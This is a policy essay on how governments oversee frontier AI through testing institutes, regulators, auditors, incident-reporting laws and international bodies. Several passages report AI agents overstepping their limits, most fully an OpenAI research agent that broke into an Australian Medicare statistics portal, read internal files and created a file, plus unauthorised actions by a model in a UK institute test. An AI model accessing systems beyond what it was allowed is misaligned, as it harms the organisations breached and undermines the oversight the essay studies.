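The simplest argument for joining the two roles is that otherwise nobody has to act on an institute's findings. When US CAISI's testers found a way to take over ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI was willing to work with them, but a less cooperative company could have launched the product unchanged. Companies can also ignore UK AISI's guidance on frontier development, which the institute isn't trying to impose on anyone.

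A second argument is that voluntary access makes an institute deferential to developers. An institute that needs a developer's permission to test its next model has a reason to be lenient about the current one. It might describe a serious flaw as an area for improvement, or privately send a criticism that it would otherwise have published.

This is hard to prove, because outsiders can't see criticisms that an institute decided not to make. The public evidence from Britain suggests otherwise. UK AISI named Anthropic's Mythos 5 as the model behind most of the unauthorised actions in its July test, although it depended on Anthropic for access to later models. But that case may not be typical, because the institute had to explain an accident of its own.

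The two arguments call for different powers. The power to fine or restrict would make findings binding. A legal right to test models would reduce deference, because the institute would no longer need the developer's goodwill. A government could give its institute that right and leave fines and prosecutions to another agency, although companies would still be careful about what they shared if the findings could reach the regulator.

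### What the EU AI Office has done with its powers

In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to restrict an AI model's availability and fine its developer (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine for inadequate safety measures is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined €600 million, or about 11 days' sales. Losing access to the European market for a few months could cost it far more.

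So far the Commission has mostly used a milder power, the request for information. Its first requests fell into two groups, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. In one group, the Commission asked about security, independent testing and the monitoring of models after release. In the other, it required more than 30 companies to provide a detailed summary of their training data and explain how they followed copyright law. These companies had neither published the summary nor joined the AI Office's informal talks on compliance.

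The larger group of requests therefore had little to do with dangerous capabilities. These requests went to companies that had stayed out of the informal talks, and they concerned a question that the office could settle without running a model. This is a sensible way for a new regulator to begin, because it is easy to prove that a company hasn't published a document. But it doesn't yet show that a joined body can turn a worrying test result into a binding decision.

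The legal force of the requests is not entirely clear. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, notes that the office titled them "Simple request for information". When the office supervises AI systems (products built on models), a company may ignore a simple request, but the office can fine it for a misleading answer. For the models themselves, Mondaq describes the requests as legally binding.

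The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models, and it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. As of early December, the Commission was not publicly known to have used these powers to restrict a general-purpose model or fine its developer. Four months is too short to call that a failure, because any serious investigation would take longer.

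The European case partly supports both sides. Mätzler describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative and says it now expects companies to have done their preparation. Defenders of separation worry about this kind of change in tone. But the office can demand answers about outside testing and security that a voluntary institute can only request. Even with these powers, it still shows deference because Europe depends on American technology.

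The European office also shows how regulatory duties can crowd out testing. On 2 December an EU ban took effect on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The AI Office shares enforcement with national authorities, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of turnover, more than twice the percentage for a frontier developer with poor safety measures. The harm is real and widespread, and the public will reasonably expect quick action, but the office has one small staff to handle the ban, copyright, complaints and frontier models. A government that combines regulation and testing should give the testers a separate budget, or urgent complaints will take up their time.

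### Ball's case for licensed private auditors

Governments can also leave much of the checking to private auditors. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that governments authorise several private bodies to certify AI developers. Participation would be voluntary, and developers that met their certifier's higher standard of care would be protected from tort liability (lawsuits for compensation) when customers misused their models.

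Ball doubts that a single central regulator could adapt quickly enough, for practical and political reasons. Nobody yet knows the best way to oversee frontier AI, so he wants several certifiers to compete, using different technical standards and ways of checking compliance. They would examine the whole company instead of one model at a time, because developers update their models almost weekly and the version an auditor tested may soon be out of date. A certifier could also pass safety information between developers, who might break competition law by sharing it directly.

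Competition among certifiers could also reward leniency. Suppose, with invented figures, that legal protection is worth $50 million a year to a developer and that a lenient certifier would save it $8 million in delays and extra work. If the government never checked the certifiers, the developer would choose the lenient one. A strict certifier would be the better choice only if using the lenient one carried more than a 16% chance (8 divided by 50) of losing the protection.

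Officials who could always recognise a lenient certificate would need to recheck about one in six certificates at random. If they recognised only half of the lenient ones, they would need to recheck one in three. There are few frontier developers, so this might mean only a couple of thorough checks a year, but the people doing them would have to be as skilled as the certifiers. Ball acknowledges the risk of a race to the bottom and includes safeguards against it. He also says a governance system should encourage developers to give the government models for national security tests. His proposal therefore still needs a public institute.

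The protection from lawsuits also has a drawback. A person harmed by a criminal who used a certified model might be unable to get compensation from the developer, even if the certifier had missed something obvious. The government would have to decide whether a certificate obtained through a careless audit still protected the developer.

### Illinois: a compulsory audit that the developer commissions

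In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent safety audits of frontier developers. The law takes effect in January 2027 and the audits begin in January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The audit requirement applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model.

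Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, each of these companies must hire an auditor every year. The Act includes several protections for the auditor's independence:

- Neither party may have a financial interest in the other.
- The developer may not make payment depend on the result.
- The auditor must have experience of working with experts in frontier model safety.
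- The report must name the people involved and disclose their conflicts of interest.

The auditor gets access to all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. For security, the developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions are understandable if the documents describe how to steal a model's weights, but they make the auditor's reasoning harder to check later.

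The state sees less than the auditor does. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and sends the redacted report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Both can request access to the report, but the developer may still remove trade secrets and security details. Only the developer and its auditor may therefore know the most sensitive findings, which could be the most important ones.

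The audit covers whether the company has complied with the law's requirements for a safety framework, which the company writes itself. The framework has to describe how the company defines its danger thresholds, but the audit clause doesn't require the auditor to decide whether they are low enough. A company with very permissive thresholds could follow them and still get a good report.

A public institute could have some influence here even though the Act gives it no formal part in the audit. The company must explain in its framework how it incorporates national and international standards, so if US CAISI or the Network published a good standard for setting thresholds, the company would have to explain publicly how it dealt with it. This can make a voluntary document more important without making the institute a regulator.

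The penalties are small for companies of this size. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the attorney general can enforce the law, according to Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315*. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million in about 26 minutes. Bad publicity from a critical audit would probably worry it more than the fine, so how much of the report the public can read matters a great deal.

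### California: designating and registering auditors

California has done more to organise the auditors themselves. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets out how third-party organisations can assess AI models for compliance with state law, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reported. When the legislature passed SB 813, ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* reported that the state would qualify and designate these organisations.

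This lets California judge an auditor before it starts work, whereas Illinois leaves that to the developer. The value of designation depends on whether the state can recognise a bad audit and remove the firm responsible. An ordinary licensing office could check a firm's ownership and its staff's qualifications, but it would need help from specialists, such as those at US CAISI, to find out whether the firm had missed a dangerous capability.

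Ball's paper and SB 813 aren't independent endorsements of the same idea, because both have ties to the organisation Fathom, though this doesn't make the idea a bad one. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he wrote the paper, but he says the views in it are his own. California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), a study of the bill's January version, names Fathom as the bill's source. That version would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety.

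### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models during training and use, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An external auditor or evaluator then assesses both, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure managers fix any problems.

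Each company chooses and presumably pays its own auditor. The accord doesn't provide for a single method of testing or a common auditor appointed by the government. The companies will meet regularly to set their own standards. US CAISI has no known role in choosing the auditors or checking their work.

On 3 December the companies met members of the administration's task force and agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They have until 31 December to hire an external auditor and until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for internal controls in place. Some auditors may therefore start work before there are any standards to check. The companies also said they would "aim" for their board committees to meet by the end of January.

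Nobody can fine a company for breaking the accord, but the accord may still have legal effects. In a negligence lawsuit, a court considers what a reasonable company would have done. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name* (2026) points out that voluntary commitments can shape that standard over time, even for companies that didn't sign. The signatories also accepted that turning the accord's steps into law might later make sense, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

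The administration isn't in a hurry to write new rules. Stan reported that its task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, on 15 October. The meeting started a 120-day period, running until 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), the task force's chairman, Jay Clayton, may allow the industry to create a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards.

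Such organisations can have real authority. The one for American stockbrokers writes rules and fines its members, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which Clayton used to chair. An AI version would need a similar public supervisor with enough technical knowledge to reject a weak rule. If US CAISI isn't that supervisor, the government will have to build the same expertise elsewhere.

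### Accreditation in Britain

Under Cavanaugh and Camilleri's plan for Britain, UK AISI would help set requirements for evaluation firms, and the UK Accreditation Service (UKAS) would certify the firms. Government departments and private customers could then buy evaluations from the same list of suppliers.

This differs from the American schemes because the customer could hire the evaluator. A power company that plans to use a model will suffer if the model fails, so it has a stronger reason than the developer to want an honest test. But it may have trouble getting deep access to the model because it is one of many customers.

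UK AISI would contribute its technical knowledge without having to inspect every firm itself. Certification would show that a firm had suitable staff and procedures, but it couldn't guarantee that a particular test was good, so UK AISI would still need to repeat some of the firms' tests and tell UKAS when the results were poor.

The proposal also has an economic purpose. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite a government estimate that the British AI assurance industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. They want UK AISI to help it grow and suggest that the institute's Inspect software could become the industry standard, which would give British firms an advantage. They acknowledge that ministers would first have to widen the institute's mandate.

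| Scheme | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor | Role of a public institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's proposal | The developer, from authorised bodies | Presumably the developer | The government | National security tests; could recheck certificates |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer | The state sees a redacted report | None in the audit, but companies must explain how they use national standards |
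| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Apparently the developer | Presumably the developer | The state, through designation and a register | None known |
| White House accord | The developer | Presumably the developer | The company's board committee | None known |
| Cavanaugh and Camilleri's proposal | A government or private customer | The customer | UKAS | UK AISI helps write the requirements |

### Conflicts of interest

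In every American scheme in the table, the developer seems to choose its own auditor. Rules like those in Illinois prevent the crudest conflicts, such as an auditor owning shares in the company or getting a bonus for a good report. But auditors may still be lenient because they hope to be hired again next year, as Stein and colleagues warn. The Illinois audit clause doesn't limit how many years a company can keep the same auditor, and a company that dislikes a report can choose another firm for the next one.

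Developers could still pay for their audits while the state chose the auditors. Each company would pay a fee, and the state would assign it an auditor from an approved list and replace that auditor after a few years. This would cost the company about the same as hiring its own auditor. But regular replacement would be difficult until more firms understood frontier models well enough to audit them.

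Public institutes can also get too close to the industry. Kelly said in 2024 that her institute needed to work "hand in glove with the companies", as well as with universities and civil society. Working closely with the companies helped the institute learn how frontier models worked, but it also made its evaluators depend on good relations with the developers whose models they had to find fault with.

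Cavanaugh and Camilleri's plan could create another conflict. If UK AISI promoted British evaluation firms while helping to set their requirements, it might be slow to admit that their work was poor, and it might favour firms that used its own software. UKAS would provide some protection by making the final decision on certification. Ministers could reduce the risk further by having a business department promote the industry instead.

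### Whether Britain should have a single regulator

In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single AI regulator. A single regulator would give UK AISI one body to take its findings to. At present, if the institute finds that a model endangers banks, hospitals and power companies, each sector's regulator has to decide separately whether its own law allows it to respond. None of these regulators supervises the developer's decision to release the model.

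A new central AI regulator would have disadvantages too. It would have to learn how hospitals and banks work, or keep asking the existing regulators that already know. It would also compete with UK AISI for the same small group of technical specialists. A narrower body that supervised only frontier developers would need fewer staff and would leave existing regulators to oversee the use of AI in their own sectors.

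Britain could create either kind of regulator without making UK AISI part of it. Parliament could give the institute a legal right to test models and publish its findings, and give the regulator the power to restrict a model or fine its developer. The main danger is that the regulator would ignore the institute. American transport law deals with a similar problem. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but cannot regulate airlines. When it sends a safety recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, the Secretary must reply in writing within 90 days. A British AI regulator with a similar duty could still reject UK AISI's advice, but it would have to give reasons, and Parliament could ask it to explain weak ones.

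## Incident reports, scientific assessment and international bodies

A regulator can respond to an AI incident only if somebody reports it. In 2026 the Australian government did not learn for nearly three months that an OpenAI agent had broken into one of its websites. The company that knew was American. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, a Czech account of the case, notes that companies could decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents.

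### The Medicare breach

Early on Friday 19 June, an agent that OpenAI was running internally to research medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way to run commands without a password on the server of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent opened patient records.

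Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens non-public files | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
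| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the weakness is real | 88 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the Australian AI Safety Institute hear of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, blamed OpenAI for the delay. "It took until September 10 before there was any notification at all," he said, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI was responsible for most of the 97 days. For the first 54 days it apparently didn't know what its agent had done, and it found out only when it reviewed billions of evaluation and training runs. It then knew for 29 days without telling Australia.

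Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before warning people, but had learned that it was better to warn them with partial information (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

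Another nine days passed inside the Australian government. OpenAI had sent its message to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where it sat for a day and a half. The agency's specialists then had to check it.

The Australian AI Safety Institute is not known to have helped find the breach or fix the vulnerability. Its absence hardly affected the repair, because Services Australia had a cybersecurity team and penetration testers. But an AI institute would have had other questions for OpenAI, such as whether the agent had tried the same thing elsewhere and whether a model already on sale might do it too. Those questions turned out to be important, because OpenAI's agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, and by October the company had notified more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents. An institute that had seen the first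 report could have warned its counterparts in the Network while each victim was still dealing with its own website.

No institute could have taken over the search for these incidents. Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have noticed the breach without the email. OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of records, using its own models for much of the reading. At that rate, US CAISI's $10 million annual budget would last less than three weeks. A government therefore has to coordinate with developers to discover incidents like this one, even if it is responsible for everything after the warning arrives.

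### Whom developers have to tell

Europe and California already had reporting laws when the agent entered the portal. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the EU AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The EU's code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, sets deadlines for a first report, ranging from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. The deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days.

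California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

| Rule | What a developer reports | Deadline | Who hears |
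|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days for the first report | The EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | California's emergency office, or another suitable authority in an emergency |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incidents | 72 hours | New York State |
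| Australia's planned law | Incidents, not yet defined | "Rapidly" | The Australian government |

Under each law, reports go to the government that passed it. SB 53 lets California pass reports to the federal government, but it doesn't require anyone to contact a foreign victim. By this route, a warning would have had to go from OpenAI to Sacramento, then to Washington, then to Canberra, and officials could have stopped it at either of the last two steps.

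The Medicare breach might not have triggered either law anyway. Under SB 53, most kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A breach involving a few files from a statistics portal probably doesn't qualify. The European duty is broader, especially as interpreted in the code of practice, but lawyers could dispute whether it covers a minor intrusion in Australia by a model that OpenAI was using internally.

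A deadline alone would also have left much of the delay. If OpenAI had followed the European five-day limit and written to Australia by 17 August, the warning would have come 24 days sooner but 59 days after the breach. To shorten the delay further, a law would have to make developers monitor their agents closely enough to notice such behaviour when it happens.

#### Australia's planned duty

On 10 November the Australian government announced that it would legislate for frontier AI. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists six duties, including rapid notification of incidents and independent evaluation of models. A new regulator would enforce the duties, and the institute would carry out the independent assessments, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The government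 plans to introduce the legislation in 2027 but hasn't yet said when the duties would start, which models they would cover or how soon incidents would have to be reported.

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the parliamentary inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting. They may be less enthusiastic about another idea from the government's review of the breach, a criminal offence for a company that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from causing harm. The threat of punishment could make companies less open, as it could with sharing models for tests. Piper Alderman points out that the announcement set no limits on how officials may use the information in a report, although the review recommended exploring protections for people who report incidents and near misses.

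Since 1976, American pilots and other aviation staff have sent confidential reports of safety problems to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes identifying details before it shares the lessons, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't use the reports for enforcement. Australia could similarly let its institute receive reports of near misses and leave serious incidents to regulators. The institute would need people who can interpret an AI agent's records, and the Australian Computer Society has asked where the government expects to find them.

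### Two scientific reports

An incident report covers one event. Governments also need to know what they can conclude from many events, tests and studies together, and two international groups have taken on that work since 2024.

The *International AI Safety Report* began at the Bletchley summit in 2023, when Britain persuaded 28 countries and the EU to support a shared scientific review of advanced AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and UK AISI provides its secretariat. More than 100 experts contributed to the second full edition, published in February 2026. The report reviews published research on what general-purpose models can do, what harm they could cause and how well safeguards work, but it doesn't recommend policies. Because a yearly report dates quickly, the team also published two shorter updates in late 2025.

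The UN General Assembly created the other group, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. They must write an annual summary that is relevant to policy but doesn't tell governments what to do, and their mandate excludes military AI. The panel issued its first report in July 2026, about five months after the General Assembly appointed its members. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change took about two years to produce its first assessment. Five months is enough time to review existing research, but not to commission much new work.

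*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) anticipated this arrangement. They thought that no single institution could lead the world to scientific agreement on AI's risks. A UN report could gain legitimacy by involving every member state, while a narrower report by independent scientists could follow advanced AI more closely. They also warned that AI's effects are harder to measure than climate change and more bound up with national rivalry.

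The rivalry has affected both reports. The US government supported the first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* but declined to back the second, according to *Time*. When the General Assembly approved the UN panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, with only the United States and Paraguay against. The scientists could continue without American support, since they rely mainly on published research. But neither group has the power to test an unreleased model or demand a developer's records, so the scientists have less to review if institutes publish less, as US CAISI has done.

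A national institute therefore can't leave its assessments to these groups. It can save a lot of time by using their work for background, because a small institute could never read and compare that much research on its own. But it still has to run its own tests to find out whether a model released last week changes their conclusions.

### Discussion at the United Nations

The same UN resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments and other interested groups. It first met in Geneva in July 2026 and will next meet in New York in 2027. Governments compare their policies, discuss the panel's findings, and receive a summary from the two co-chairs. The Dialogue can't pass binding rules, inspect developers or investigate incidents.

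Its main advantage is that everyone can take part. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI looked at seven international AI initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries belonged to none of them. The Network has only ten members. An agent that searches the internet can reach a hospital in any country outside the Network. The governments of those countries have few other places to ask for help or object to the rules that larger countries are writing.

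The size of the meeting also makes agreement harder. A few specialists from the Network's members can discuss how to split a set of test questions until they agree, but nearly 200 delegations with different interests could not do that in a couple of days. A national institute may get more from the Dialogue by offering to help countries that have no institute with testing than by trying to write technical methods there.

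### A warning channel between the United States and China

Rival governments also need to exchange warnings so that neither mistakes an accident for a deliberate attack. If an American AI agent escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese power company, the Chinese government might think the US government had ordered it.

After a summit between President Trump and President Xi, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents. The agreement, described in Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), also included regular talks, with another exchange due by November. The United States said both sides had agreed to call these talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement.

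The channel could let one government quickly tell the other that an attack was an accident and that it was trying to stop it. As far as is publicly known, neither side has defined which incidents it must report or given the other a right to check its explanation. Either side can also refuse a call. In February 2023, when American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart and Beijing refused.

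An institute can make such a message more believable by supplying technical evidence. US CAISI could help work out from an agent's records what its instructions were and where it departed from them, and Chinese specialists could compare this with what they saw on their own network. But American officials can send an accurate warning only if the developer has told them about the incident. The agreement also does not help third countries, and would not have warned Australia any sooner.

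### The proposal for a containment body

On 13 October, around 400 scientists from 34 countries called for an international body to oversee AI systems that can carry out cyber-attacks. The body would set standards for containing these systems and keep a registry of significant security incidents, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. The signatories, who include Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, don't think voluntary commitments are enough, and they also want developers to keep frontier models off external networks at first, under independent oversight.

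Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, didn't sign the letter. He has argued that the recent incidents were mostly engineering failures and are weak evidence about existential risk. The signatories partly agree with him. Lowyat.NET's *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes their letter, which calls some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". A containment standard makes sense on either view. If ordinary precautions would have prevented a break-in, it should be fairly easy to write them down and check whether a developer has taken them.

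When an agent has attacked organisations in many countries, the developer could file one report with the registry, whose staff could find the right contact in each government. No national law provides for this. The staff might also notice that several apparently separate incidents involved the same model or the same type of weakness.

The scientists say the registry should eventually be public. The Medicare emails show why it couldn't be public at once. Government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. Security researchers often give a software company about 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, and a registry could have a similar delay.

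The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems. She may be right about incidents within the Commission's reach. But the EU AI Office has no duty to warn the Australian government, and even the Commission learned of some incidents from the press.

### Four models from 2023

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues, 2023) describes four possible institutions, each with a different job. A government could support one without the others.

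| Model | What it would do | Closest equivalent in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build scientific agreement on AI's opportunities and risks | The *International AI Safety Report* and the UN panel |
| Advanced AI Governance Organisation | Set standards, help countries adopt them and perhaps monitor compliance | None; the Network agrees test methods but doesn't monitor anyone |
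| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop or acquire advanced AI and give more countries access to it | None |
| AI Safety Project | Bring researchers, computing power and models together for safety research | Grant programmes such as UK AISI's Alignment Project |

Governments have made most progress with the commission, which is the cheapest and requires them to give up the least. Ho and colleagues expected that politics could obstruct it, and the American refusals support this. They also expected a joint safety project to have trouble getting models from developers. Anthropic's decision not to give UK AISI Mythos 5.1 suggests that the problem would be severe, because an international laboratory would have even less influence in Washington than a close ally does.

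The Collaborative now looks the least likely of the four. Ho and colleagues worried that sharing powerful AI widely could also spread its dangers. The US government used a similar security argument in 2026 when it asked developers to withhold new models from Britain. A government that hesitates to let a trusted ally test a model will probably not help an international body distribute it.

The containment body would be a small version of the governance organisation. It would be easier to agree on because it would cover a single type of danger and wouldn't have to decide how much risk from AI is acceptable in general. It would still need a way to check whether developers had followed its standards.

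### One central body or several

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) compares a single international AI organisation with a collection of separate ones, drawing on the history of trade, environmental and arms control agreements.

They argue that a central body has more political weight and may be able to hold members to its rules. Taking part in a single body also requires fewer staff. By late 2026, a small country that wanted to follow international AI safety had to keep up with the Network, the UN panel, the Global Dialogue, the standards organisations and a series of summits. Kenya belongs to both the Network and the UN, so its officials have to cover meetings on similar subjects with far fewer people than Britain can send.

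However, central bodies are slow to create and hard to change. UN members agreed to set up a scientific panel in September 2024, and its first report appeared 22 months later. The peer Lionel Tarassenko estimates that this is between five and six generations of frontier models. The Network adapted much faster. When the American government lost interest in "safety", the members changed the Network's name and kept comparing test methods.

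Cihon and colleagues also describe a conflict between breadth and depth, since demanding rules deter countries from joining and a large membership tends to weaken the rules. Together, the Network and the Global Dialogue show both effects. Separate bodies also let governments "forum shop" by taking each issue to the body that suits them. The United States voted against the UN panel but belongs to the Network and negotiated directly with China. This weakens the UN, but the United States might not have taken part in a single body at all.

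They concluded that a central body could improve on a fragmented system if it were designed well, but could lock everybody into something worse if it were not. Events so far support keeping scientific review, test methods and crisis messages separate, because different countries are willing to take part in each. Incident notification is the best candidate for a central body. A developer whose agent has reached systems across the internet may not know whom to warn in 50 countries, and a missed message can leave a victim exposed for weeks.

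### What aviation and nuclear safety can teach

Aviation has had a central body since the 1940s. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, sets standards for aircraft, pilots and airports. National authorities license airlines and inspect their planes, and ICAO audits those authorities. A country that can't meet a standard has to tell ICAO how its own rules differ.

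ICAO can't fine anyone, but its members can enforce its standards by restricting airlines from countries that fall short. In May 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration decided that Mexico's aviation authority didn't meet ICAO standards, and Mexican airlines couldn't add new routes to the United States until September 2023. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues proposed something similar for AI. An international organisation would certify countries whose regulators met its standards, and members would refuse to trade in certain AI products with uncertified countries.

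Aviation also has a clear rule about who warns whom. Under an annex to ICAO's founding convention, the country where an accident happens must notify other countries with a stake in it, including the countries where the aircraft was designed and built. A plane crash is obvious where it happens, but the developer of an AI agent may be the only party that knows about an incident, so the warning usually has to go the other way, from the developer's country to the victim's.

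National authorities also keep the right to act on their own judgement. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the American authority that had certified it followed two days later. A country that relied completely on the American certificate would have kept the aircraft in service for those two days.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has two jobs that people often confuse. Under agreements that countries have signed, its safeguards inspectors have the right to visit nuclear sites to check that those countries aren't diverting material to weapons. In nuclear safety, the agency is closer to an adviser. It publishes standards that are generally not binding and sends expert teams to review reactors or regulators when a country invites them. National regulators license nuclear power stations, inspect them and can shut them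 down.

A body that "inspects AI like the IAEA" could therefore follow either of two very different models. Under the safety model, a government could invite foreign experts to review its institute's containment after an accident like UK AISI's in July, and governments could start doing this quickly. The safeguards model would need a treaty that let foreign inspectors into American and Chinese developers' data centres, and neither the US nor China has shown any sign of accepting this.

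Nuclear safety also has a notification treaty, which AI lacks. The Soviet Union didn't warn its neighbours after the Chernobyl explosion on 26 April 1986, and workers at a Swedish power station discovered the radiation two days later. Five months after the explosion, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It requires a country to tell others without delay, directly or through the IAEA, about an accident that could affect them.

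A similar AI treaty could be short, but it would place the duty to notify on governments, which may know nothing about what a private developer's agents have done. Each member would first need a national law requiring developers to report to its government. The United States has no such federal law, so an American promise to notify others would depend on what companies chose to disclose and what state governments passed on.

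Both comparisons are limited because aircraft designs and reactors stay in service for decades, while a frontier model may be out of date within months. ICAO usually takes about two years to turn a proposal into a new standard. An AI body could set lasting rules about who reports what, but it would need a much faster process for technical details such as how to isolate an agent.

### The American objection and the replies to it

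The US government rejects worldwide AI regulation. At a UN Security Council debate in September 2025, the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, spoke against "centralized control and global governance" of AI. He argued that cooperation between sovereign nations would do more good than international bureaucracy. His argument gets some support from the UN panel's slow start and from the prospect of countries with very different political systems trying to write rules for technology built mostly by American companies.

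But the objection is much stronger against a world regulator than against shared warnings. A government that receives an incident report keeps all its powers, and the United States has already agreed to exchange warnings with China. The United States could support a registry on the same grounds, although companies might fear that a report would lead to lawsuits or investigations abroad.

In November 2026 the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called for "global guardrails" after UK AISI's experts told him that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. ASPI's *Early Edition* (2026) relayed the Guardian's report of his remarks. He also said that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

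UK AISI had just produced a result that supported Burnham's case for acting quickly. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra completed the institute's hardest cyber test in 5 hours and 18 minutes, using about $50 worth of tokens. The testers had expected the test to last for months. They used a version of the model without the public version's safeguards. The result is also a warning about how to write the guardrails, because an international agreement that relied on this test to define a dangerous model would have needed a new test almost immediately.

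Many scientists want binding limits as well. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people called for an international agreement on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, including a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons. Jackson (2025), in *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*, noted that the group didn't insist on a particular route. They suggested that a few countries could draft the limits, scientists could work out how to verify them, and a treaty could follow. In early December 2026 governments were not publicly known to be close to such an agreement. King Charles had invited people to an AI safety summit at Buckingham Palace that week, but a summit can't bind the American government to rules it has said it will not accept.
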